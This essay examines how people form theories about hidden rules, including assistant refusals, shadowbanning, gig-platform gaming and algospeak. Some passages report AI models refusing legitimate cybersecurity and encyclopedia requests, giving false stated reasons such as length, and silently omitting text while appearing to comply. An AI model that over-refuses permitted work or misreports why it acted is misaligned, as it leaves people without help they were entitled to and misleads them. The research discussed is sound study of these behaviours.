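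Many assistants can now open web pages and run code, so these mistakes matter less. They also concerned what the assistant could do, not what its refusal policy allowed. But partial answers and unstated limits can mislead people about a refusal policy in the same way. A nurse who does not notice that an answer is incomplete will not be surprised by it, and so has no reason to form a theory.

### Does it help to state one's credentials?

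When an assistant refuses a professional's legitimate question, the professional might naturally guess that it lacks information about who is asking. Explaining often helps with people. A pharmacist, for example, may answer a question about fatal doses more readily after hearing that the caller is a nurse. O'Brien and colleagues mention a related belief among users of software that writes programs from a description, who tended to assume that giving it more information always improves the result.

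*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this assumption in cybersecurity. The study tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from students taking part in an approved exercise, so a refusal would normally be a mistake.

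| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Containing a security term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Containing no such term | 11.2% |
| Stating or implying authorisation, for example "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| Prompts from the authorisation group after rewriting to remove the statement | 13.7% |

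Claude refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs.

Students who said they had permission were refused nearly twice as often as those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may mark the request as sensitive, or may make the prompt look like a jailbreak, since attackers often claim to be security researchers. A pharmacist can verify a caller by phoning the hospital back, but a model that sees only text cannot check the claim. Because anyone can type it, it is weak evidence that the user is honest.

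A student would have struggled to discover this from experience. The models answered 78 per cent of the time even with the statement, so a student who always mentioned the competition would usually get an answer and could easily conclude that mentioning it worked. The student would need to send about 200 similar prompts with the statement and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation for comparing two rates.

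People may be more likely to mention their authorisation when they are about to ask for something risky, so the task, rather than the statement, could explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues tried to separate the two by having a model rewrite the prompts without the statement but with the same technical request. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, which suggests that the statement itself caused some of the refusals.

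The rewriting test has a weakness, however. The researchers describe rewriting prompts that a model had refused. If they resubmitted only those, the refusal rate could only fall, and some prompts might have succeeded on a second try without any change. They don't report resending the original prompts for comparison. The one rewritten prompt they print also changed more than the claim of authorisation. In a request for a tool that tries default passwords, the stated purpose changed from "to train our cyber athletes" to "to enhance our skills".

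The researchers also used keywords to identify statements of authorisation. Their list included clear signals such as "blue team" and "authorized", but also "our network" and "competition", which a student might use without meaning to offer credentials. They used set phrases to detect refusals as well. When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35 per cent as refusals, compared with 50 per cent for the automatic method. One of its triggers was a warning that something could be "misused for" harm, which a complete and helpful answer about malware might well contain. The method may therefore have exaggerated the gap in refusal rates between risky-sounding prompts and others.

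The paper's most striking figure is a 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts with both a security term and a statement of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to these statements. So may the separate safety classifiers that companies have added. The study gives good reason to doubt that stating credentials reliably helped with the models it covered, but the evidence that it hurt is weaker. The study covered only cybersecurity, so it does not show whether the nurse should mention being a nurse.

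The underlying guess was partly right, because companies care who is asking. But members of verified access programmes prove their identity outside the conversation, where it is harder to lie about it.

### The banned-word theory

Users might also naturally guess that the model reacts to particular words. The cybersecurity figures seem at first to support this, since the models refused prompts with security terms 2.7 times as often as other prompts. A student who replaced "exploit" with a milder word would have had a reasonable theory.

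The theory explains only a small share of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues looked for 11 terms, and their percentages imply that fewer than 40 of the 291 refused prompts contained any of them. About seven refusals in eight must have had some other cause. Students also asked for different things in the prompts with and without these terms, which may explain some of the difference in refusal rates.

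The researchers then tested how well statistical models could predict refusals from different kinds of information. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model using only whether a prompt contained a security term or a statement of authorisation scored 0.57, while one using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text, scored 0.83.

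Refused prompts also tended to resemble each other. On average, the models had refused 33 per cent of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12 per cent of the ten closest to an answered one. The boundary between refused and answered prompts therefore seems to depend largely on the general meaning of a request. Using a synonym may move a prompt slightly away from that boundary, but the student cannot see where the boundary is or how far the prompt has moved.

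### When the same request gets different answers

People can sometimes work out a hidden rule quite accurately. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark for every part of their stay, expecting a total score of 0 or 1 out of 10, and got 2.5. Users then tried different combinations of marks to see whether the total could go lower. They could change one mark at a time and compare the totals, without changes in demand or competition affecting the results. They still disagreed about the reason for the floor. Some thought the site was deliberately flattering poor hotels, and others thought the calculation was wrong.

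Assistant users can try again almost as easily, but unlike the hotel guests, they may get a refusal once and an answer the next time from the same prompt, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened. They asked several models to repeat, word for word, 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as abortion, policing and religion. They ran the whole set again every two weeks during the summer of 2025, so they could see which pages a model sometimes repeated and sometimes refused.

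| Model | Average refusal rate | Pages sometimes refused and sometimes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 0.10% |

DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31 per cent of the pages on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but it did so consistently. A user who kept asking about those subjects could probably learn what to expect. GPT-4.1 was much less predictable. The pages it switched between refusing and repeating over the summer outnumbered those it refused in an average round. A strict hidden rule can therefore be easier to learn than a milder one that the model applies erratically.

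Some of the switching may have come from the researchers' procedure. In mid-August they began resending shortened versions of pages that a model had refused as too long, so a page could change from refused to repeated because it had been shortened. Policy changes could also have caused some of the switching.

A repeated test gave stronger evidence that chance affects refusals. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, but when Dai and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 more times, the model refused it 75 times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. The researchers suggest that the model is least consistent when a text is close to the limit of what it will allow.

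A user could easily mistake chance for a rule. Suppose a model refuses a request 75 per cent of the time, whatever its wording. Someone who is refused and then tries three new wordings has a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one answer by luck. That person would probably credit the wording that got the answer and use it again. If two people each sent the request once, there would be a 38 per cent chance that only one got an answer, and they might then look for a difference between their accounts to explain it.

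People could see the role of chance by sending the same prompt several times, but few seem to do this. O'Brien and colleagues originally wanted to study users who were surprised to get different answers to the same prompt, but they found no clear evidence of such surprise in their first sample of 500 conversations because not many users repeated a prompt. Users understandably don't do this often, since most want an answer and rewording the question seems a more promising way to get one.

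The exact rates may not apply to ordinary questions or to current assistants, because asking a model to recite a long encyclopedia article is unusual and both OpenAI models have since been replaced. Classifiers that send requests to a fallback model could also be more consistent than GPT-4.1's refusals.

### When the rule changes without notice

Even a correct theory can go out of date. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and OpenAI announced no change. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter did not become stricter on the subject. A user who switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could have concluded that the policy had changed and then that it had not.

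In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30 per cent soon afterwards. GPT-5's increase came from only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues concluded only after repeated tests that refusals had probably increased. At the time, Texas legislators were debating a bill that would let people sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but do not claim to have established it.

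Few individual users could do the same. Someone whose question about abortion medication succeeded in August and failed in September might have suspected bad luck, different wording or a change of policy. Without a record of earlier prompts and the patience to repeat them, the user could not tell which explanation was right. An Uber driver whose pay changes from one month to the next has a similar problem, but also has to allow for changes in demand.

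The models' stated reasons for refusing were unreliable too. Nearly 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. For example, it refused to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on the grounds that the article was extraordinarily long and complex. The article is long, but the researchers found more than 380 instances in which the model had repeated a longer one. When they shortened refused texts and tried again, the model repeated some but refused others, still citing length, so a user who believed the explanation would have kept cutting the text.

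GPT-5's stated reasons were often different. One was that it could not verify recent claims about real people, although it repeated many other pages with recent information. Models learn to produce such explanations during training, and the explanations may not describe what caused the refusal. Sometimes the models appeared to cooperate but left out or replaced part of the text without giving a reason. Dai and colleagues did not count those responses in their refusal rates.

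Assistant users are still better placed than Airbnb hosts to learn some hidden rules. A developer who sees a labelled fallback every time a request involves writing an exploit can learn that rule within a day and check it against what the company has published. Testing a finer theory, such as that one phrase works better than another, takes many more trials than most people will ever run. Users are likely to keep following such theories, just as hosts keep logging on, because doing so takes little effort and something good eventually happens afterwards.

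## How theories spread and what happens when a company disputes them

When a YouTube creator's views suddenly halve, it helps to know whether other creators have the same problem. If they do, YouTube may have changed something; otherwise, the cause is more likely to lie in the creator's own videos. Creators mostly find out by asking each other, as Sophie Bishop describes in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019). Bishop followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers (video bloggers) between 2015 and 2018, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people who worked in the industry, such as talent agents. One vlogger described messaging friends to ask, "are you having a terrible week too?"

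Bishop uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies that creators share to keep their videos visible and their income steady. Bishop does not mean "gossip" as an insult, since the creators had few better sources. One said that asking YouTube was "about as useful as a chocolate teapot", and another said the company denied making changes even when creators sent it screenshots.

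Creators' gossip can include a fairly good test of a theory. YouTube gives subscribers a page that lists new videos from the channels they follow, and by early 2018 many creators suspected it had begun leaving some out. The vlogger Carly Rowena used an Instagram poll to ask fans whether a recent video had appeared on their page. Rachel Levin, an American vlogger, had already asked fans on Twitter for pictures of their pages at a particular hour and received 41, some of them irrelevant. YouTube never confirmed the change, but Bishop thinks the pictures contain evidence of it. They at least showed Levin something that only subscribers could see. But fans who had missed a video may have been keener to reply, so the pictures could not show how often videos were left out.

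In other gossip, creators pass on advice that nobody has checked. When one vlogger worried on Twitter about making too many videos at too low a quality, another replied that there was "something in the YouTube playbook" about rewarding 15 minutes of content a week. Both had large followings, so many aspiring creators could have picked up the rule from the exchange.

Creators often share the best gossip in private. Some full-time vloggers had their own Facebook group, and even a group for small London channels asked applicants for proof that they lived locally and posted regularly. The Internet Creators Guild charged between $75 and $500 a year and gave members a log of suspected platform changes, compiled from creators' observations. One vlogger, a student when the guild started, could not afford to join and said, "I don't know anything about algorithm changes if they happen". People with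 small channels, who have little data of their own, therefore also hear less from others.

A group's membership also affects which theories it takes seriously. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, argued that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from one white creator to another, but she could not prove it with the information available to a single channel. The vloggers who told Bishop about good experiences with the algorithm were often white and middle-class. A group of such vloggers might see little reason to investigate Victory's complaint.

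### Experts who sell advice

Some people make a business of explaining the algorithm. Bishop (2020), in *Algorithmic experts*, studied two prominent Americans, Matthew Patrick and Matt Gielen. Patrick, known as MatPat, ran a gaming channel with 11 million subscribers, and Gielen had co-written a well-known article on reverse engineering YouTube's algorithm. Both also ran consultancies, which gave them far more data than an ordinary creator had. Bishop calls their explanations algorithmic lore, meaning stories about how the algorithm works that mix experimental results with assumptions.

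The data came from a narrow range of channels. Gielen's work relied on an animation channel, and Patrick's examples included channels about gadgets, animals and skateboarding. One of Gielen's charts supported the advice to make videos between 10 and 13 minutes long, but did not show what each video was about or who had made it. If established channels tended to make videos of that length, their existing audiences could explain the result, and a new creator might gain nothing by stretching a six-minute video to ten.

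Experts also avoided some of the most informative tests. Patrick wanted to ask his whole audience to unsubscribe and subscribe again, to see whether newer subscriptions brought more views, but admitted he had never dared. Losing subscribers would have hurt the channel, and experts need to stay on good terms with YouTube. Uber drivers who suspect a penalty for declining trips also risk hurting themselves if they test for it.

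When experts lacked evidence, they offered opinions. At one talk Bishop attended, a woman with a science channel said that her audience had become 90 per cent male as it grew, and asked how to reach more women. The expert replied that women "aren't as interested in science", even though the expert's own lectures explained that YouTube uses demographic data, including gender, to decide who sees a video. The woman's audience had been evenly split between men and women when she started, which doesn't suggest that women lacked interest.

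Bishop's broader criticism is that experts present themselves as YouTube's adversaries while teaching creators to give the company what it wants, such as a channel that sticks to one topic. Their advice may well work if YouTube rewards what suits its business. The criticism applies more strongly to what experts leave out, because a creator who hears only about video length and thumbnails will look for the cause of low visibility in their own work. MacDonald (2023), in *How It Actually Works*, likewise found the experts' knowledge largely speculative. Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, analysed 179 YouTube videos about the algorithm and found that they still presented visibility as something creators could achieve through metrics and self-discipline.

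### Drivers' forums and pooled records

Drivers use Facebook groups, Reddit and dedicated sites such as uberpeople.net to swap strategies, complain and compare theories. These forums are good for quick answers and sympathy, but Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gig2Gether* that they are poorly organised for working out how a platform behaves. Forums for a single platform also make it hard to tell whether a problem is specific to that platform or common to gig work.

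Gig2Gether is a prototype website where workers from different platforms can upload their income and expenses, see combined figures and share stories. Sixteen workers from three platforms tried it for seven days. They used it to support each other and plan their finances, and suggested that they could use the combined figures to investigate theories about the algorithms together. The trial was too small and short to settle any such theory, but it shows that some workers would share their records, which a joint investigation would require.

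With enough records, drivers could test the belief that declining trips leads to a longer wait by comparing waits after declined and accepted trips in the same area and at the same time of day. Researchers have already worked with a labour organisation to build the Shipt Calculator, which uses delivery workers' data to audit how an algorithm sets their pay. In New York City, an economic analysis of data from the Uber and Lyft apps led to a minimum pay standard for drivers.

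### When the company denies it

Shadowbanning is the popular name for limiting the reach of a user's posts without telling the user. Instagram influencers often suspect it when a post gets far fewer views or likes than usual. In 2018 Instagram said shadowbanning was not real. Some influencers then gave up the theory, reasoning that the company knew more about its algorithms than they did. Others came to trust Instagram less and each other more.

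In *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), Kelley Cotter calls this kind of denial black box gaslighting. Gaslighting normally means making someone doubt their own memory or judgement. Drawing on interviews with 17 people and a study of influencers' online discussions, Cotter argues that platforms can do this because people regard them as the authority on their own algorithms. A denial can make users doubt what they have seen, and make anyone who keeps criticising the platform look irrational. Her argument does not require Instagram to have intended that effect.

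Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "shadowban". An influencer who reports one means that a post reached almost nobody, while Instagram's denial means that the company did not set out to hide the post. Both can be right, because Instagram hid recent posts under some hashtags after users had reported content there. An influencer who used one of those hashtags could lose reach even though nobody at the company had singled out the account.

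The Conversation reports that in 2018 Facebook and Instagram became the first major platforms to admit reducing engagement with "borderline" content, which Mark Zuckerberg described as including sensationalist and provocative material. YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar policies. The general suspicion that platforms quietly show some posts to fewer people was therefore correct, and it was misleading to say simply that shadowbanning does not exist. However, these policies do not necessarily explain why a particular influencer's posts did poorly in a given week.

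Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues studied how marginalised users try to find out whether a platform has shadowbanned them. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024), they surveyed and interviewed users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Many of those who believed they had been shadowbanned felt frustrated and thought less of the platform. Participants tested each other's suspicions and reported back, which the researchers call collaborative algorithm investigation. Earlier research had found that platforms disproportionately moderate posts by marginalised people, particularly Black and transgender users, so the suspicion had some basis.

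Users' evidence that they have been shadowbanned varies in quality. In a US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, the most common way for users to diagnose their own shadowban was to notice a drop in engagement, which 44 per cent had done, while 42 per cent had looked for their posts from a second account. Checking from a second account is better because it can show that a post is missing from a page where it should appear, although personalised results can mislead users, as they misled the Airbnb host who searched for their own listing. A drop in likes shows only that fewer people liked the post. Even so, some interviewees in the study by Delmonaco and colleagues treated a gap in views between similar posts as definitive proof.

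Samuel Mayworm, one of the researchers, recommends that platforms validate users' experiences instead of denying them, and explain why they suppress certain kinds of content. A platform can confirm that a user's reach fell, since it has the figures. But if it did not limit that user's reach, saying that it did would strengthen a false theory. The user needs to know what caused the fall, and usually only the platform has the records to show it.

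### How much is ordinary variation?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2021 that the company could not promise steady engagement because most people look at less than half of their feed (Tubefilter, 2021). He has since added that many followers do not open the app on the day of a post, according to Search Engine Land. A post can therefore do much worse than the one before it without any change to the algorithm. Dazed reported that he also conceded that Instagram had not always explained its decisions well enough and that people would inevitably draw their own conclusions.

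One of those conclusions, that Instagram was limiting posts to 7 per cent of a person's followers, spread as a message for users to copy and post. Users who posted it asked their followers to like and comment so that more friends would see their posts. Instagram denied the claim in January 2019, but PolitiFact later found an identical message circulating again. The request for likes may have helped the rumour survive. Instagram does rank posts partly by whom a user interacts with, so followers who liked and commented probably did see more of the person who posted the message, even though the 7 per cent limit was false.

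Reddit is one of the few places where researchers could check people's suspicions against the truth. Reddit does shadowban some users, and people who post in its r/ShadowBan forum get an automated reply showing whether they are among them. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such posts over ten years. Only 3,247 came from people who were actually shadowbanned, so 96.6 per cent of the suspicions were false. The researchers also surveyed people who had recently posted there. The most common reason for suspecting a ban, given by 16 per cent, was less engagement than expected. Some had mistaken technical glitches for a ban.

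The figure exaggerates how often users were wrong. People could post in the forum out of curiosity, as the researchers acknowledge, and Reddit can also secretly remove a single post without shadowbanning its author. In the survey, 10.6 per cent mentioned a removed post. These users would count as having a false suspicion, although Reddit might well have hidden something they wrote. But even if half of the false suspicions were excluded for these reasons, more than nine in ten of the remaining suspicions would be mistaken.

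Pooling records makes such mistakes less likely but does not prevent them. Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok suppressed one side in disputes over immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. In April 2026 they followed 67 political accounts and recorded the views on 2,753 videos every hour, which gave them 556,946 observations. When they analysed all the hourly figures together, as other studies had done with pooled posts, they found a gap in reach between the two sides. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance appeared to be less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>.

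That calculation treated each hourly view count as independent evidence. But a video with few views at three o'clock will usually have few at four, and videos from the same account tend to perform alike. The half a million counts came from only 67 accounts, and when the researchers compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. The side that looked suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic, so account size and language could explain differences that had seemed political.

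Their result rules out moderate or large suppression of one side among these accounts, but not a small effect or a limit on individual posts. There was too little content about immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion about it. Forum readers can easily make the same mistake by counting fifty posts about a shadowban as fifty separate pieces of evidence. The posts are much weaker evidence if most of the posters had read the same complaint that morning.

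### Claims that a model has become worse

Users of AI assistants have their own version of the shadowban theory, which is that the company has secretly made a model worse, perhaps to save money. They have less reason than YouTube creators to keep their observations in private groups, because they don't compete with each other. But random variation in an assistant's answers can mislead them too, and a user who has just read that the model has declined is more likely to notice a bad answer.

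In August 2025 many users complained, correctly, that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, but they became more frequent and persistent, so the company opened an investigation in late August. It found three separate faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes their effects, and Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* gives some of the dates.

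| Fault | Effect on answers | Models and dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Lower quality | A small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 5 August to 4 September, with more affected from 29 August |
| Errors on some servers | Odd characters or broken code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips | Claude chose poorer wording more often | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

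In late August, a Haiku user and an Opus user could have been complaining about different faults, while a Sonnet user might have noticed nothing. Anthropic said this produced a confusing mix of reports that did not point to one cause. Still, I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) reproduces a status update in which the company thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it find the faults.

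Anthropic rejected the theory that it had weakened Claude on purpose and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users have to take the company's word for this, much as influencers had to take Instagram's. But Anthropic's denial is more credible than Instagram's in 2018 because Anthropic acknowledged the drop in quality and gave specific causes and dates, which users could compare with their own experience. The denial is fairly narrow, though, because a company can weaken answers for reasons other than demand, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's silent limit in 2026.

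The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 are harder to assess. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic quietly changed the tool and that developers said the changes made it perform worse. By this account, the users were right that something had changed, but the drop in performance is their own judgement. Goldman does not say what the changes were or why Anthropic made them. A coding tool consists of a model and the software around it, which controls, for example, what instructions and files the model receives. If Anthropic changed only the software, developers could see worse code and wrongly blame the model.

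The dispute over Codex in February 2026 concerned accounts that OpenAI had flagged and rerouted to an older model. At first, not every version of the tool showed users a notice. OpenAI had warned in its launch announcement that developers and security professionals might be affected while it adjusted its policies and classifiers. A user who suspected that a weaker model was doing the work could therefore have been right about both the change and its cause, but might still have been wrong to think that OpenAI had weakened the product for everyone. The user also could not tell whether a software bug, an overcautious classifier or something in their own requests had caused the flag. The announcement did not estimate how many legitimate users OpenAI would flag by mistake, so it does not show what share of the complaints were justified.

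The three disputes partly support the idea that rumours are more reliable about whether something changed than about why. Claude's users noticed a real decline in 2025, but those who blamed deliberate throttling were wrong if Anthropic's account is accurate. The Claude Code complaints also suggest that users can detect a change, but they provide little evidence about how well users explain one. Codex is a partial exception because OpenAI had published the mechanism, so users could read the right explanation.

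But people remember these disputes because something had changed. Nobody has counted the complaints about models that were working normally. The Reddit figures suggest that there could be many, and that one person's suspicion is poor evidence. A rise in complaints from many people is more informative. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are normally bad and a fault raises this to 6 per cent. Someone who sends 100 requests would expect six bad answers instead of five, and could not reliably tell the difference. Across 100,000 requests there would be about 6,000 instead of 5,000, far too large an increase to be due to chance.

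Complaints are a less reliable signal than a count of bad answers, because publicity can increase complaints even when quality has not changed. A company can check complaints against its own records, as Anthropic eventually did. Users could make a partial check by agreeing on a set of prompts, running each one many times on fixed dates, and publishing every result, including those that show no change.

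## Adjusting work to satisfy a hidden rule

Drivers who believe that an app raises fares when few drivers are available can create the shortage themselves, as drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, did in 2019. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report, describes a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, and the fare went up. In Youn and Theodorou (2019), *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, one driver explains that they knew when each plane landed and logged off five minutes before. The surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and then everyone logged back on to collect it.

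The scheme needed cooperation. A driver who logged off alone would lose work without raising the fare, and one who stayed online while the others logged off could pick up a passenger at once. Sharing a car park probably helped, because the drivers could talk to each other.

Drivers had tried to organise the same thing online. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes how Uber drivers regain some autonomy by guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. According to Warwick Business School, where Möhlmann worked, the researchers interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. In one exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge came, and another warned that Uber would find out. The posts don't show how often this worked.

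Some drivers also avoided UberPOOL, a service in which strangers share a car. Some accepted the first passenger and then logged off so that the app could not send them on a detour for a second. Others ignored UberPOOL requests altogether, although their agreement with Uber required them to take part. One wrote that the requests stopped after two or three days, and joked about this supposed punishment. The driver at the UK workshop, by contrast, accepted unwanted trips for fear of losing later ones. Drivers who ignore only one kind of request have less to fear, because the likely penalty is fewer of the trips they don't want.

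Lyft said that fraudulent behaviour could lead to deactivation, and Uber said the log-offs were neither widespread nor permissible. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, replied that drivers were working together within the companies' terms to cover their basic needs. Ten days before the ABC News story, drivers around the world had switched off their apps for part or all of a day in a strike over pay. The strikers had stopped work, but the more than a hundred drivers at the airport were sitting in their cars ready to drive, so the shortage that the app measured did not exist. The airport scheme was therefore a clear case of gaming, whatever one thinks of the drivers' pay.

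### Hosts and influencers

Cheng and Foley analysed 545 forum posts about Airbnb's algorithm and classed 78 as manipulation, 74 as resistance and 54 as experimentation. They had searched for posts containing the word "algorithm", so the counts do not show how common these responses are among hosts generally.

One host advised others to keep making small changes to the wording of a listing, so that the algorithm would treat them as "staying active and engaged". The same host advised them to avoid declining requests and never to cancel. The first tip is a way to game the algorithm, because rewording a description gives guests no new information. Never cancelling does benefit guests, and Airbnb presumably wants hosts to do it. Some hosts reported better business after they declined fewer guests, edited their listings more often or switched on instant booking, but they could not tell which changes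 had helped.

A rule that hosts resent may have a good purpose. Cheng and Foley suggest that, to reduce racial discrimination, Airbnb may penalise hosts who decline guests. The company did not explain this, so a host who declined guests for reasons unrelated to race might see the penalty as arbitrary. One host who declined "a fair number" of guests decided to stop worrying about penalties and concentrate on doing a good job.

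Instagram influencers, who earn money by having a large, attentive following, argue about such choices. Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, followed their discussions from September 2017 to January 2018, mainly in closed Facebook groups. The influencers mostly agreed that Instagram shows a post to more people if it attracts likes and comments early on, but they disagreed about how to act on this.

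Some influencers formed "pods", private groups whose members like and comment on each other's new posts. Pods often set a minimum length for comments so that the algorithm would treat them as genuine. Other influencers followed large numbers of accounts, hoping to be followed back, and later unfollowed those that had not done so. People who used these tactics stressed efficiency and the need to stay competitive. One compared a pod to hiring a nanny, and another pointed out that pods did not "yet" break Instagram's terms of use.

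Critics of pods believed that the algorithm could recognise real relationships, so they thought the best approach was to build them by answering comments and posting original work. "Instagram just wants us all to act like human beings," one wrote. Some also thought pods defrauded the brands that pay influencers to reach an audience. The two camps had much the same information about the ranking, and their choice of tactics seems to have depended on their ideas of what an influencer should be. So knowing what a system rewards is not enough to predict how people will respond to it.

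Cotter prefers "playing the visibility game" to "gaming the system", because calling it gaming blames users and overlooks the company that wrote the rules. The point is fair, but pod members still write comments that don't reflect interest in the post. Pods also put pressure on other influencers, who may fall behind if they refuse to join.

### Coded words

Some TikTok creators write "seggs" for "sex", "le$bean" for "lesbian" or "unalive" for "kill", hoping the platform's filters will not recognise the subject. This vocabulary is called algospeak. It resembles the slang of earlier online communities, but its main purpose is to get past automatic moderation, and viewers must be able to work out what it means.

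In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed creators and found that they used algospeak to avoid unjust penalties for posting about harmless subjects that TikTok seemed not to want. The creators thought it helped prevent penalties, but it often made the content worse. A sex educator who cannot name a part of the body clearly teaches less effectively, and people who search for the ordinary word may not find the video.

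News organisations also change their wording to avoid being flagged. According to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found that TikTok sometimes flagged its videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately, so its staff now put symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. They avoid substitutes such as "corn" for "porn", because these can be specific to one language or group and the broadcaster publishes in 32 languages.

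TikTok creators who alter words are acting on a theory that certain words are banned, and assistant users might form a similar theory. The creators' theory is just as hard to test, because a creator whose altered word is allowed does not learn whether TikTok would also have allowed the ordinary word.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

Media and communication scholars Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund argue that platforms draw the line between gaming the system and legitimate strategy to suit themselves. They call this "platform paternalism". In an account published by Rutgers University, Petre says the line is blurry, yet people on the wrong side of it are treated as cheats and offenders instead of as people who misread the rules. She told the advertising trade publication AdExchanger that platforms appear as neutral guardians of a meritocracy, which obscures that they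 are private companies protecting their profits. The researchers want decisions about what counts as manipulation to be more democratic.

Some companies sell help with their own scoring systems, which supports this argument. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, call the practice "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, charges people for information about how different factors affect their score. The dating app Tinder announced a paid coaching service to help users improve their results, but later abandoned it. Sax and Wang point out that a company that sells such advice has a reason besides the fear of gaming to keep its system hard to understand, since fewer people would pay for advice about a system they already understood.

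Some of the lines platforms draw are not arbitrary, even when they serve the platforms' interests. Passengers at Reagan National paid more because of an artificial shortage, and an Airbnb host's false "child safe" label could mislead a family. One can object to both without caring about the platform's profits. *Le$bean* is different because it misleads no one and only gets a video past a filter that should have allowed it anyway.

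*The Right to Game AI-Systems* goes further than Petre and her colleagues by proposing, as a deliberately speculative idea, that people should have a right to game automated systems in areas such as insurance, health and welfare, where decisions can seriously harm them. The case for this right is strongest when the system is wrong about the person and offers no workable appeal. It is much weaker for an assistant's limits on dangerous knowledge, because getting round them puts other people at risk without giving them a say.

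### A model of gaming

Computer scientists have studied gaming mathematically under the name strategic classification. A classifier here is any rule that sorts people or requests into accepted and rejected. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with unread books, after which the number would no longer be a good predictor.

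Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule, *f*. Contestant sees the rule and may change some features from *x* to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant picks the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), the benefit of the result minus the cost of the change. Jury wants the decision to be correct for the original features, so it needs a rule that still works after Contestant has reacted to it.

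Rejected people therefore change their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than the least they would have to give up to get it. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so people will give up as much as 2 to be accepted. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) sets the gain from acceptance at 1, which changes only the scale.

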